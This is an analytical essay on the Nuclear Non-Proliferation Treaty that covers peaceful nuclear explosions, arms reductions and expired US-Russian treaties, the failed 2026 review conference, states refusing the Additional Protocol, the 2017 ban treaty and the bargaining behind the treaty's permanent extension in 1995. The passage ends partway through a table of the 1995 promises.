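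The Soviet Union went much further, with 124 peaceful nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988. Its engineers made a reservoir in Kazakhstan, created underground storage caverns and sent shock waves through the earth to map its layers. In 1966 they used a 30-kiloton explosion to squeeze shut the shaft of a gas well in Uzbekistan, which put out a fire that had burned for almost three years. Some of these uses worked, but several explosions leaked radioactivity. A 1971 test for a canal in northern Russia sent fallout abroad, which the 1963 treaty against atmospheric tests also prohibited. The Soviet government never dug the canal, which would have needed about 250 explosives.

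The IAEA prepared to act as the international body that Article V required. It held technical meetings from 1970, drew up guidelines for observing explosions and set up a small office for the explosion service in its secretariat. An advisory group studied the legal and practical questions until 1977. But the agency never arranged an explosion, and the special agreement meant to govern the service never came into being.

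India's explosion of May 1974 showed how hard it was to tell a civilian device from a weapon. The Indian government called it peaceful and said it would help with mining and earth-moving, but Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, acknowledged in 1997 that it was a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem when they agreed in 1974 to limit their weapons tests to 150 kilotons. They had to negotiate another treaty setting the same limit for peaceful explosions, because otherwise either country could have tested a larger weapon and claimed it was for civil engineering.

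By the 1980s hardly anyone wanted the peaceful nuclear explosions the treaty had promised. Conventional explosives and machinery could do most of the work without fallout, and oil companies had other ways of breaking rock. China was the last nuclear power to defend peaceful explosions, and it dropped its demand for an exception to the planned test ban in June 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature that September, prohibits every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. A future conference of its members could consider allowing peaceful ones, but only by consensus.

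The test ban has 187 signatories and 178 ratifications but is still not in force, because some of the countries that must ratify it have not. NPT members have nevertheless treated the question of Article V as settled. A committee at their 1995 conference recorded that the benefits promised in the article had not materialised, and in 2000 the full review conference agreed to interpret the article in the light of the test ban. The article remains in the treaty because amending the treaty would be very difficult.

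Non-nuclear states lost little when Article V lapsed. Its terms were precise, but the peaceful nuclear explosions it promised proved almost worthless, and nobody found a way to provide them without also providing or testing a bomb. The peaceful technology covered by Article IV has kept its value, and inspectors can distinguish most of it, such as radiotherapy machines and reactors that run on imported fuel, from weapons work. Enrichment is the hardest to distinguish, but it also makes a country independent of foreign fuel suppliers, so Iran continues to claim a right to it and the United States continues to resist.

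## Has the disarmament promise been kept?

The five nuclear-weapon states have kept part of the promise. The world has less than a fifth of the nuclear warheads it had in 1986, because the United States and Russia gave up tens of thousands of them. But the five states have dropped or never carried out many of the steps they agreed with other members in 2000 and 2010. Since February 2026, no treaty has limited the two largest arsenals.

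### The arsenals and the treaties

The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT came into force in 1970 and about 70,000 by 1986. The total had fallen to about 12,187 by January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and Russia and the United States held 83 percent of the stockpiled warheads.

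The total number of nuclear warheads has been falling because the United States and Russia dismantle old warheads faster than the nuclear powers deploy new ones. SIPRI expects this trend to reverse in the coming years. The usable stockpiles have already begun to grow. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts them roughly 130 warheads higher than a year earlier.

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, agreed on a series of limits:

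| Treaty | Signed | Main terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Restricted defences against missiles | United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States left in 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads each | Expired in 2009 |
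| START II | 1993 | 3,000 to 3,500 long-range warheads each | Never came into force |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads each | Replaced by New START in 2011 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

These treaties limited missiles, bombers and the warheads assigned to them, but did not require either country to destroy a warhead. Each government decided what to do with the warheads it withdrew. Some of the largest cuts happened without a treaty. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons.

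New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits, and later offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired. The United States did not reciprocate. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026) reports that American officials called the expiry "the end of an era" and argued that an agreement between two countries no longer fitted the strategic situation.

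The main change is that China is building up its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, and that it had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields by January 2026. By around 2030 it could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States. It would still have far fewer warheads, since even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of either country's current stockpile.

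### The steps agreed in 2000 and 2010

In 2000 the review conference agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament. The best known is an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. Three more asked members to bring the test ban treaty into force, refrain from testing until then, and negotiate within five years a ban on producing uranium and plutonium for weapons. One asked the United States and Russia to bring START II into force, conclude a START III and preserve the ABM Treaty. Another asked all five nuclear-weapon states to make further cuts, disclose more about their arsenals, lower alert levels and rely less on nuclear weapons. The other seven included regular reporting, inspection of surplus bomb material and making cuts irreversible.

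The most specific steps soon failed. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia renounced START II the next day. The two countries never concluded START III, and talks on bomb material have not begun. Kimball (2026) notes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that China, Russia and the United States are among nine countries still holding up the test ban. However, none of the treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states has announced a nuclear test explosion since 1996, and the American and Russian arsenals kept shrinking.

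The 2005 conference did more damage to trust. The Bush administration, supported by Russia and France, refused to honour the earlier agreements because "another government" had made them in different circumstances. In *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, Müller and Wunderlich (2020) consider this a failure of compliance. They think it ended any hope of disarming step by step under the NPT, because a government has little reason to negotiate a further step if the other side's next leader may disown the previous one.

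The 2010 conference tried again with a 64-point action plan, including 22 points on disarmament. The conference reaffirmed the undertaking to eliminate nuclear weapons and asked the five nuclear-weapon states to report in 2014 on their progress. They submitted reports, and the United States and Russia brought New START into force in 2011, which the plan had also called for. But the nuclear-weapon states had weakened many of the disarmament proposals before accepting the plan, and at the 2015 conference they blocked measures they had agreed to in 2010. By then many non-nuclear states were looking for a way to proceed without them, which led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

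### How each side judges the record

The nuclear-weapon states can point to large reductions. The American stockpile fell 88 percent, from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 3,748 in 2023, and Britain and France also reduced theirs after the Cold War. Christopher Ford, the State Department official who defended the American reading of Article IV in 2005, praised his country's "excellent" record at a United Nations conference in Japan (*Some Thoughts on Disarmament Ethics in the Real World*, 2007). *The Origin and Interpretation of Article VI* (2008), a published reply to Ford's legal work, says that Article VI was aimed mainly at ending the nuclear arms race, which the superpowers had done by 1991.

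Article VI also covers general disarmament by every party, so a nuclear-weapon state can argue that other countries share the responsibility, and that it should not have to give up its bombs while its rivals keep large armies. But nobody is seriously negotiating general disarmament either, which weakens the argument.

Governments also say that disarmament depends on security conditions. The Arms Control Association's *Disarmament* reports that progress was originally expected to come as the international situation allowed. The United States made a version of this argument in 2026, when it asked for talks among all five nuclear-weapon states because of China's build-up. China replied that the United States was trying to pass on the "special and primary responsibilities" of the country with the largest arsenal. But Russia has more warheads in total by most estimates, and China's arsenal is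 growing.

Non-nuclear states object that the nuclear powers are largely responsible for the conditions those powers complain about. Müller and Wunderlich also make this objection, as do Sethi and Samudra (2026) in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*. The objection is strong because each of the five nuclear powers can cite the others' weapons as a reason to keep its own, and by that reasoning none of them would ever have to disarm.

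Critics also point to what the nuclear powers are building. All nine nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals in 2025. Britain raised its ceiling on warheads in 2021 and no longer publishes the size of its stockpile. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in French warheads and said that France would also stop publishing its total. Replacing an old missile does not necessarily enlarge an arsenal, but building weapons designed to last for decades suggests that a state does not expect to disarm soon.

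In June 2026, Kimball concluded that none of the five could credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. At that time, none of the nuclear-armed states were negotiating with each other to limit or reduce their weapons, either. The lack of talks is the hardest criticism for the five to answer. If the article requires only negotiations, as their defenders often stress, past cuts do less to make up for it.

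### Was there ever a grand bargain?

Slow disarmament breaks a bargain only if non-nuclear states gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for a promise of disarmament. Ford (2011), in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, argues that the treaty is primarily about non-proliferation. In his reading, its ban on spreading weapons is clear, mandatory and almost unchanged from the Irish resolution of 1961, while its articles on peaceful use and disarmament are vague because the negotiators repeatedly rejected stronger wording. He says that American diplomats invented the phrase "three pillars" only in the 1980s, to shift attention away from disarmament. He accepts that there might have been no treaty without Article VI, but says that negotiators often include "feel-good palliatives" so that the losing side gets something.

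The German political scientist Joachim Krause goes further and calls the bargain a myth of the "liberal arms control community". He made this argument in a 2007 debate in the journal *International Affairs*. Hiemann reviews the debate in *Die nukleare Ordnung in der Krise* (2007). Krause holds that governments followed their immediate interests, and that most of those that accepted the vague wording depended on a superpower. Michael Rühle, then a NATO adviser, agreed and added that the idea of a bargain is dangerous, because a country seeking the bomb can use slow disarmament as an excuse.

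William Walker, whose essay had started the debate, considers the NPT a great bargain in which disarmament and non-proliferation carry equal weight. In *International nuclear order* (2007), his reply to critics, he insisted that the treaty is essentially a contract and rejected the claim that it is not a disarmament treaty. Müller and Wunderlich call Article VI "the essential condition" for non-nuclear states to accept the ban. With Jana Baldus, they argue in *The global nuclear order and the crisis of the nuclear non-proliferation regime* (2022) that most states would hardly have given up the bomb, and let five others keep it, without a concession in return. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, also treats the treaty's aims as equal and regularly criticises the five for moving slowly on disarmament.

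In *Disarmament as Politics*, Harries (2015) found evidence for both views in the negotiating record. Many governments expected disarmament to follow. Fred Mulley, a British minister, told the Geneva committee that the treaty "will not last" without some progress. But when India and Sweden proposed tying the treaty to specific disarmament measures, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made clear that this would end the negotiations. Sweden gave way, and even Jorge Castañeda, who had proposed the disarmament article on Mexico's behalf, called it an "imperfect obligation". Most governments thought an unequal treaty was safer than having more nuclear-armed neighbours.

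Harries's account fits the evidence best. Ford understates what other countries asked for when he says the General Assembly's mandate left disarmament for later, since resolution 2028 also demanded "an acceptable balance" of obligations. US allies such as Japan and Italy also wanted a disarmament commitment, so the demand did not come only from countries with a grievance against the superpowers. Müller and Wunderlich probably overstate the commitment's importance as a condition for joining, because states had other reasons to join and accepted a text with no deadline. The non-nuclear states knew the promise was vague, but even a lopsided exchange gives them reason to complain if the nuclear states do little in return.

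### The 2026 review conference

The latest review conference, held in New York from late April to 22 May 2026, tested how much the five nuclear-weapon states were still willing to promise. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, issued his first draft unusually early, on 6 May. It had 91 operative paragraphs, compared with 289 in the unsuccessful 2022 draft (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). Viet hoped a short text would be easier to agree on, and it later shrank from 13 pages to eight.

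Most of the cuts were in the section on disarmament. The first draft mentioned the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, and a halt to producing material for bombs. It criticised the expansion and modernisation of arsenals. It also repeated the principle that making the NPT permanent in 1995 had not given the five nuclear-weapon states a permanent right to their weapons. The final draft contained none of this, according to the United Nations record.

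Smaller changes in wording also weakened the text. The first draft expressed concern about the consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons. This became "the use" and finally "nuclear war". Mexico objected that this trivialised their use, since the world had learned what the weapons do from two bombs and from tests. "Urge" became "call on". Members now only recalled the 2000 undertaking to eliminate arsenals, with the qualification "in accordance with Article VI". A passage on keeping human control over nuclear weapons had wide support, but Russia considered it unnecessary and Viet removed it.

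The final draft asked the five nuclear-weapon states for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions", rather than for negotiations. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments even while they quarrelled over who was to blame for the lack of talks. The United States also tried to delete the draft's support for the test ban treaty, but it stayed in because most members insisted on it. The draft would also have had the five discuss their national reports with other members, but only in the next review cycle and in a "private plenary" (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*).

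The conference failed over the sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, not over disarmament. Viet could have put the draft to the conference and made the United States or Iran object in public. He said afterwards that he held back to stay neutral and because he already knew there was no consensus. The United States then proposed separately adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process, but Russia and China opposed this and it failed too.

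The two previous conferences had also ended in disputes over a region. In 2015 the United States, supported by Britain and Canada, rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document because it referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops occupied. Goodman sees the same pattern in all three conferences and argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that review conferences should not focus on regional issues. That might produce more agreed documents, but a document agreed in 2026 would have contained very little on disarmament. There were also more potential objectors in 2026 than in 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that North Korea or Ukraine might have caused the failure if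 Iran had not.

### Do failed conferences matter?

Before the 2026 conference, some observers argued that the treaty does not need an agreed document. Inspections and nuclear trade continue without one. After the conference closed, the United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that members' legal obligations continue too. History partly supports the observers' view. Disputes over disarmament prevented an agreed review in 1980, 1990 and 1995, yet France, China and South Africa joined the treaty soon after the 1990 failure. The 1985 conference succeeded, although arsenals were close to their peak, because the United States and the Soviet Union decided to cooperate. The agreement reached in 2000 did not prevent the ABM Treaty from ending two years later.

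A conference's result is therefore a poor measure of the treaty's health or of progress on disarmament. But Elbahtimy, who attended the 2026 conference, calls the argument that documents do not matter "self-soothing". The conference had never before failed three times in a row, and he thinks a treaty also depends on its members' willingness to invest in it. The failures also have a practical effect, because members use agreed documents to set standards for the five nuclear-weapon states, and the most recent ones date from 2010. The next conference is in 2031, so at least 21 years will pass between agreed reviews.

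The reaction to the failure may be a better warning than the failure itself. In 2015 Harries wrote that if traditional supporters stopped defending the treaty's value, it would probably be a sign of serious damage. That has not happened, and members in New York still expressed broad support for the NPT. But Elbahtimy found that many of its traditional supporters did not care whether the weakened draft passed.

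## Have non-nuclear states withheld new obligations because disarmament stalled?

Some have, and Brazil has been the most explicit about it. But most non-nuclear states accepted tougher inspections while complaining that disarmament had stalled. The few refusals that mattered came mainly from countries that also had commercial, military or regional reasons to refuse.

### How the tactic works

Linkage means that a non-nuclear state refuses new obligations until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament. The state keeps its existing promises, so it does not build a bomb and inspectors continue to check its uranium. It refuses only what the treaty does not require, most often the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary.

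A country risks little by declining an optional agreement, since doing so breaks no rule. Threatening to leave the treaty would put more pressure on the nuclear powers, but it would also alarm the country's neighbours and endanger its imports of reactor fuel. Brazil (2015) argued in a report to that year's review conference that proliferation concerns do not justify new restrictions on countries that have already renounced nuclear weapons, and that members should consider any new commitment in light of what the nuclear powers have done to disarm.

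Withholding new obligations is easy but not very powerful. A nuclear-weapon state will make concessions only if it wants the new obligation more than it wants to keep the weapons or policies at stake. The United States would like inspectors to have wider access to Brazilian laboratories, but probably not enough to change its nuclear strategy. Countries would have more influence if many of them refused at once. But most want inspectors to have wide access in neighboring countries, which gives them a reason not to take part.

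### Who has refused the Additional Protocol?

Under the protocol, a state must also report on its fuel-cycle research, nuclear waste and trade in listed nuclear equipment, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In June 2026, Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna counted 140 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force. The five nuclear-weapon states and India also have protocols, bringing the total to 146.

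In mid-2025 the IAEA counted 47 states that had a safeguards agreement but no additional protocol in force. That number has probably changed little, because Guinea and Somalia, the latest countries to accept the protocol, were not among the 47. Many of the 47 have hardly any nuclear material. The more important states without a protocol in force include Argentina and Brazil, which enrich uranium, and Egypt, which is building Russian reactors. Algeria signed a protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

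Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from 2016 and stopped in February 2021 on its parliament's orders, after nearly three years of renewed American sanctions. It too withheld inspections to put pressure on a nuclear power, but it wanted sanctions relief rather than disarmament.

Governments also disagree about whether the protocol is really optional. Japan and the EU (2026) call it part of the current standard for verification, because inspectors need it to rule out hidden activities. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil opposes making it the standard. A United Nations record of a preparatory meeting for the 2026 review conference includes a similar warning from a group of states that turning voluntary measures into legal duties would damage the agency's credibility. A country that withholds consent to press for disarmament has a practical interest in keeping the protocol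 optional, since it cannot bargain with its consent if everyone treats the protocol as compulsory.

### Brazil, Argentina and Egypt

In December 2008, Brazil adopted a *National Strategy of Defense* that rules out accepting additions to the NPT while the nuclear powers have made no progress on their own disarmament. NTI's *Brazil's New Defense Strategy* treats this position as a formal refusal of the Additional Protocol.

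The condition is hard to meet because Brazil has never said how much disarmament would be enough. The American and Russian arsenals had already shrunk by tens of thousands of warheads when Brazil adopted the strategy, and New START did not change Brazil's position either. At the 2010 review conference, after President Obama had promised to seek a world without nuclear weapons, Brazil let the final document encourage all states to accept the protocol but still refused to accept one itself. In May 2026, it gave a clearer standard when it called the disarmament commitments of 2000 and 2010 the best roadmap that members had agreed on (Brazil, 2026).

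Sceptics see a commercial and military motive behind Brazil's argument. NTI notes that the protocol would give inspectors more access to the navy's enrichment programme, which is meant to produce fuel for submarines. In 2004 Brazil had a dispute with the IAEA because it hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind screens, to protect what it said was valuable technology. According to a leaked 2009 cable from the US Embassy in Brasília, the Brazilian disarmament official Santiago Mourão expected Brazil to become a major supplier of nuclear fuel and said that it would oppose making the protocol a universal requirement. The cable is an American account of his remarks, but it fits Brazil's public position.

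Brazilian research also finds mixed motives. De Jesus argues in *O Brasil e a não-proliferação, o desarmamento e o uso pacífico* that Brazil's government between 2003 and 2010 wanted to press the nuclear powers to disarm while protecting its freedom to develop peaceful nuclear technology. Costa compares Brazil with Argentina, which also rejected the protocol, and finds that in the 2000s Brazil prioritized technological independence and international status, while Argentina prioritized export markets.

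Argentina and Brazil also needed the protocol less than other countries did, because they already inspected each other. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on enrichment technology in 2011, it made the protocol a condition of sale but accepted a regional inspection system like theirs as a temporary substitute. This exception removed one of the few commercial penalties for refusing the protocol.

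Egypt's main condition for accepting new obligations concerns Israel's nuclear weapons. Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981. It has since refused the Additional Protocol, declined to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention and left the nuclear test ban unratified. It argues that it should not accept further limits while Israel's nuclear plants remain uninspected. Egypt also complains about the five nuclear-weapon states. At the 2026 conference it said stagnant disarmament had created distrust between countries with and without nuclear weapons, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Delivers Joint Statement at NPT Meeting*. But deep cuts by all five would not reduce Israel's arsenal, so they would probably not be enough to change Egypt's policy.

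### The dispute over shared fuel plants

Similar arguments arose in the 2000s over plans to stop more countries from building enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 2003 ElBaradei, as head of the IAEA, suggested restricting enrichment and reprocessing to plants under multinational control. An expert group he appointed set out options in 2005, from guaranteed fuel supplies to shared ownership of plants. Governments and other organisations proposed emergency fuel reserves.

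Many developing countries feared that these schemes would divide the treaty's members a second time, into countries that made fuel and countries that had to buy it. President Bush's 2004 proposal to restrict enrichment sales had added to that fear. In June 2009 developing countries on the IAEA board held up detailed work on the fuel reserves. That November the board approved a Russian reserve by 23 votes to 8, with Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa among those against.

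Opposition weakened once it was clear that buyers would not have to give anything up. In December 2010 the IAEA's board approved the agency's own fuel reserve, which later opened in Kazakhstan. The resolution affirmed that countries kept the right to produce their own fuel. No country voted against it, though Argentina, Brazil and South Africa still abstained.

South Africa's votes are hard to explain by stalled disarmament alone. It has had an Additional Protocol since 2002 and supports other countries adopting one, so it was not refusing all new obligations. It also had large uranium deposits and was considering a return to enrichment at the time. Argentina and Brazil had enrichment industries to protect. For all three, a scheme that might one day discourage new enrichment plants would have been a commercial risk even if the nuclear powers had been disarming quickly.

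### The 2017 ban treaty

Other countries responded to slow disarmament by writing a treaty of their own. In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another country station them on their territory. Its members make an extra promise rather than withholding one in the hope of trading it, as states practising linkage do. They hope that nuclear weapons will come to seem as illegitimate as chemical and biological ones.

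The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) came into force in January 2021. By November 2026, 101 states had joined or signed it, according to *The status of the TPNW* (2026) by Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which supports the ban. At least three-quarters of the countries in Oceania are full members, and the share in the Americas is nearly as high. In Europe, only Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Malta and San Marino are members, while Liechtenstein has signed but not yet joined.

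Most of the states that joined gave up little, because they belonged to no nuclear alliance and many were already in nuclear-free zones. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither has any of the 33 countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Those 33 would have to give up that protection to join.

The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join the ban treaty. They said that it ignored the security conditions that made deterrence necessary, and credited nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia. In 2018 all five nuclear-weapon states said that the treaty contradicted the NPT and risked undermining it. A draft at the May 2026 review conference mentioned the ban treaty without endorsing it, and France and the United States objected even to the mention, according to the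 Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

The claim that the ban undermines the NPT is unconvincing, because the ban's members remain bound by the NPT and some take on additional inspection duties. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains that members which had an Additional Protocol in January 2021 must keep it. Members without one need only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, although a nuclear-armed state that joined would have to accept wider inspections. Members without a protocol can therefore still refuse one until disarmament advances. Brazil, which signed the ban on the first day, could become a full member without accepting a protocol.

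The argument about deterrence is harder to answer, because the ban does not protect a country that feels threatened by a nuclear-armed neighbour. The ban has also not changed the nuclear powers' behaviour so far.

### Would more disarmament win more cooperation?

Linkage rests on the assumption that non-nuclear states would do more for non-proliferation if the nuclear powers disarmed. Knopf (2012) reviewed the arguments for and against this in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* and concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for non-proliferation, though he expects the effect to be modest.

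Knopf distinguishes two possible effects of a nuclear power's behaviour. It might lead another country to want a bomb, as when Indian officials cite China's arsenal as a reason for India's, or it might make other countries less willing to help enforce the rules. Knopf thinks fairness is the strongest reason to expect the second effect. People who feel cheated often refuse to cooperate even when refusing harms them, and governments may do the same. A country could turn down stronger inspections out of resentment even though it does not want its neighbours to have the bomb.

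Critics reply that countries seek or renounce nuclear weapons for other reasons, such as a threatening neighbour. They also point out that the United States and Russia made deep cuts after the Cold War without any visible rise in support for non-proliferation. In International Security's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a summary of his research, Knopf answers that non-nuclear states judge the nuclear powers less by the number of warheads than by policies that show an intention to give up the weapons eventually. American ratification of the test ban would be one example.

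Knopf's answer is plausible, since the 13 steps of 2000 include more than cuts. But it also makes his claim harder to disprove, because a supporter can dismiss any cut that brings no cooperation as the wrong kind of signal. His conclusion also rests partly on the inference that disarmament must matter to some countries, because the arguments against a connection do not apply to all of them. That makes some effect likely but does not show how large it is.

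Statistical work gives the idea less support. Matthew Kroenig, in *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2016), found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal and several outcomes, including whether other countries sought the bomb and how they voted on non-proliferation in the Security Council. This is good evidence against the view that fewer American warheads produce more cooperation, but it does not test Knopf's version, in which policies matter more than the number of warheads.

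Some critics expect disarmament to do harm because allies that lose confidence in American protection might build their own bombs. Bleek and Lorber found that security guarantees do reduce the incentive to develop nuclear weapons (reported in Gartzke and Kroenig, 2014). But a guarantee does not necessarily weaken when the arsenal behind it shrinks. An earlier project led by Knopf found that allies judge American promises by the quality of the relationship, defence cooperation and regular consultation, rather than by the number of warheads.

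Dissatisfaction with disarmament does not by itself lead states to refuse new obligations. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa form the New Agenda Coalition, which has campaigned for disarmament since 1998. All but Brazil and Egypt have an Additional Protocol. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) also calls progress on disarmament inadequate, yet all of the initiative's twelve members, including Japan, Germany, Nigeria and the Philippines, have the protocol. Brazil stands out for its naval enrichment programme and Egypt for its nuclear-armed neighbour. Slow disarmament may still strengthen their resolve, and it certainly makes their refusals easier to defend.

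Better relations did seem to help in Indonesia's case. In 2009 its government said that it would ratify the test ban once the United States had done so. In May 2010, a month after the United States and Russia signed New START, Indonesia announced that it would go ahead without waiting. It ratified in 2012, though the United States still has not. Indonesia had no enrichment industry to protect and no neighboring nuclear-armed rival, which may be why a modest sign of progress was enough.

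## What did non-nuclear states get for making the treaty permanent in 1995?

In return for making the treaty permanent, non-nuclear states got a list of disarmament goals, more thorough reviews and a resolution on the Middle East. Unlike the extension, these promises were political rather than legally binding. Only one had a deadline, which was to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban by 1996. The nuclear powers kept that promise, but the ban is still not in force.

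### Why the treaty first ran for 25 years

The United States and the Soviet Union originally wanted a treaty with no end date, which members could leave only by using its withdrawal clause. Several American allies objected. The US Embassy in Bonn (1967) reported in April that the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, opposed a treaty "of unlimited duration". In October a West German diplomat told American officials that this was the key point in his government's attitude to the treaty. Roshchin, the Soviet negotiator, had repeatedly said that the treaty should last 1,000 years, according to a telegram from the US State Department (1967).

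Italy first asked for a right to leave after a review conference. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967) records the American reply that this would in effect limit the treaty to five years and encourage members to prepare for its end. The Italian diplomat Rinaldo Petrignani thought inspections would prevent such preparations. Robert Kranich, an official at the agency, responded with what the two men called the "eight months pregnant" argument, that the treaty would ban making bombs but not preparing to make them. A member could lawfully stockpile plutonium, and inspectors would have nothing to report until it diverted some to weapons. A country that suspected its neighbours of preparing might feel it had to do the same.

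Italy then proposed a fixed term. Its delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, said that an unlimited treaty would put future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967). His amendment left the number of years blank and would have renewed the treaty automatically for every member that had not given six months' notice. Switzerland also wanted a fixed term, and argued that non-nuclear states could not bind themselves forever if the nuclear powers failed to limit their weapons.

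In January 1968 the American and Soviet co-chairmen proposed the compromise that became part of Article X. The treaty would last 25 years, and then a conference would decide on an extension by a majority of all parties. Australia's prime minister thought even 25 years was too long to give up the nuclear option, according to the National Security Archive. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) explains fixed terms as insurance that governments use when they cannot predict how an agreement will affect them. Italy and West Germany were in that position in 1967, when nobody knew whether the treaty would stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

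In 1988 India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the United Nations that the treaty would expire in 1995, and Nigeria's delegate said much the same. Thomas Graham, a lawyer for the US arms control agency, disagreed. In *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989), he argued that the 1995 conference could make the treaty permanent, extend it for one fixed period after which it would end, or extend it for a series of periods. He argued that the conference could not end the treaty immediately, and that the treaty would continue if the conference reached no decision.

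The negotiating record supports Graham's view of the conference's powers, because Egypt had accepted the 25-year clause on the understanding that it could not be used to end the treaty. His claim about a deadlock was an inference, since the treaty's text does not cover one. Graham also concluded that the conference could not attach conditions to an extension without amending the treaty, and any nuclear-weapon state could block an amendment. Non-nuclear states would therefore have to accept promises made outside the treaty.

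### The bargaining in New York

Every nuclear-weapon state except China made permanent extension a major aim of its foreign policy. The United States led the campaign, and ambassadors and trade officials toured foreign capitals to gather support. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) reports that many governments supported extension in exchange for aid and trade favours. Only about 60 countries had nuclear facilities, so the question had little direct bearing on many of the others.

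The nuclear powers also made public concessions in the two weeks before the conference opened on 17 April. Britain promised to withdraw its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998. Britain and France stopped asking for the planned test ban to exempt safety tests, and the Security Council updated its security assurances of 1968.

In the opening debate, about 80 countries supported making the treaty permanent, 10 opposed it and 7 preferred something else. Many non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot to protect them from pressure. Vice President Al Gore told the conference that secrecy would be undemocratic, and the members never agreed on how to vote.

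Canada's proposal, one of three before the conference by the 5 May deadline, was a single sentence making the treaty permanent. *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995) describes how Canadian diplomats identified 74 governments to lobby, most of them undecided or only leaning one way, and collected signatures in New York. The proposal had 65 signatures by 1 May and 90 by 4 May, a bare majority of the 178 parties, and eventually reached 111. Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland were reluctant to sign early because they feared that a secure majority would cut short the negotiations on what the nuclear powers would give in return.

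Mexico proposed making the treaty permanent, with a list of recommended disarmament measures, but did not look for co-sponsors. It was in a currency crisis and under American pressure. Indonesia and ten other states proposed extending the treaty for 25-year periods that would renew automatically unless a majority voted to stop. They settled on this only in late April, after the conference had begun, and just three more states joined them.

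South Africa proposed the compromise. It supported permanence in principle, but wanted members to agree on a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, negotiated the details with a group of 25 countries. According to the Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, he later ranked the proposal second among the reasons for the outcome, after members' shared resolve to extend the treaty in some form.

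Dhanapala asked members to agree that a majority favoured permanence, which nobody could deny. This allowed the conference to adopt the extension, the principles and the review process on 11 May without a vote. Supporters called the package "permanence with accountability" (Selezneva, 2025).

The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that several countries objected immediately after the decision, with Egypt, Nigeria and Syria refusing to support permanence. Malaysia's delegate said that a secret ballot would have produced a different result, but that is doubtful because at least 22 of the 111 co-sponsors of Canada's proposal would have had to abandon it. The conference had not made the extension depend on the other decisions, so breaking the promises would not end the treaty, although Iran's delegate called the extension "conditional".

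### What happened to the promises

| Promise in 1995 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Finish negotiating a test ban by 1996 | Finished on time, but not in force |
| Begin talks at once on a ban on producing bomb material | Talks have not begun |
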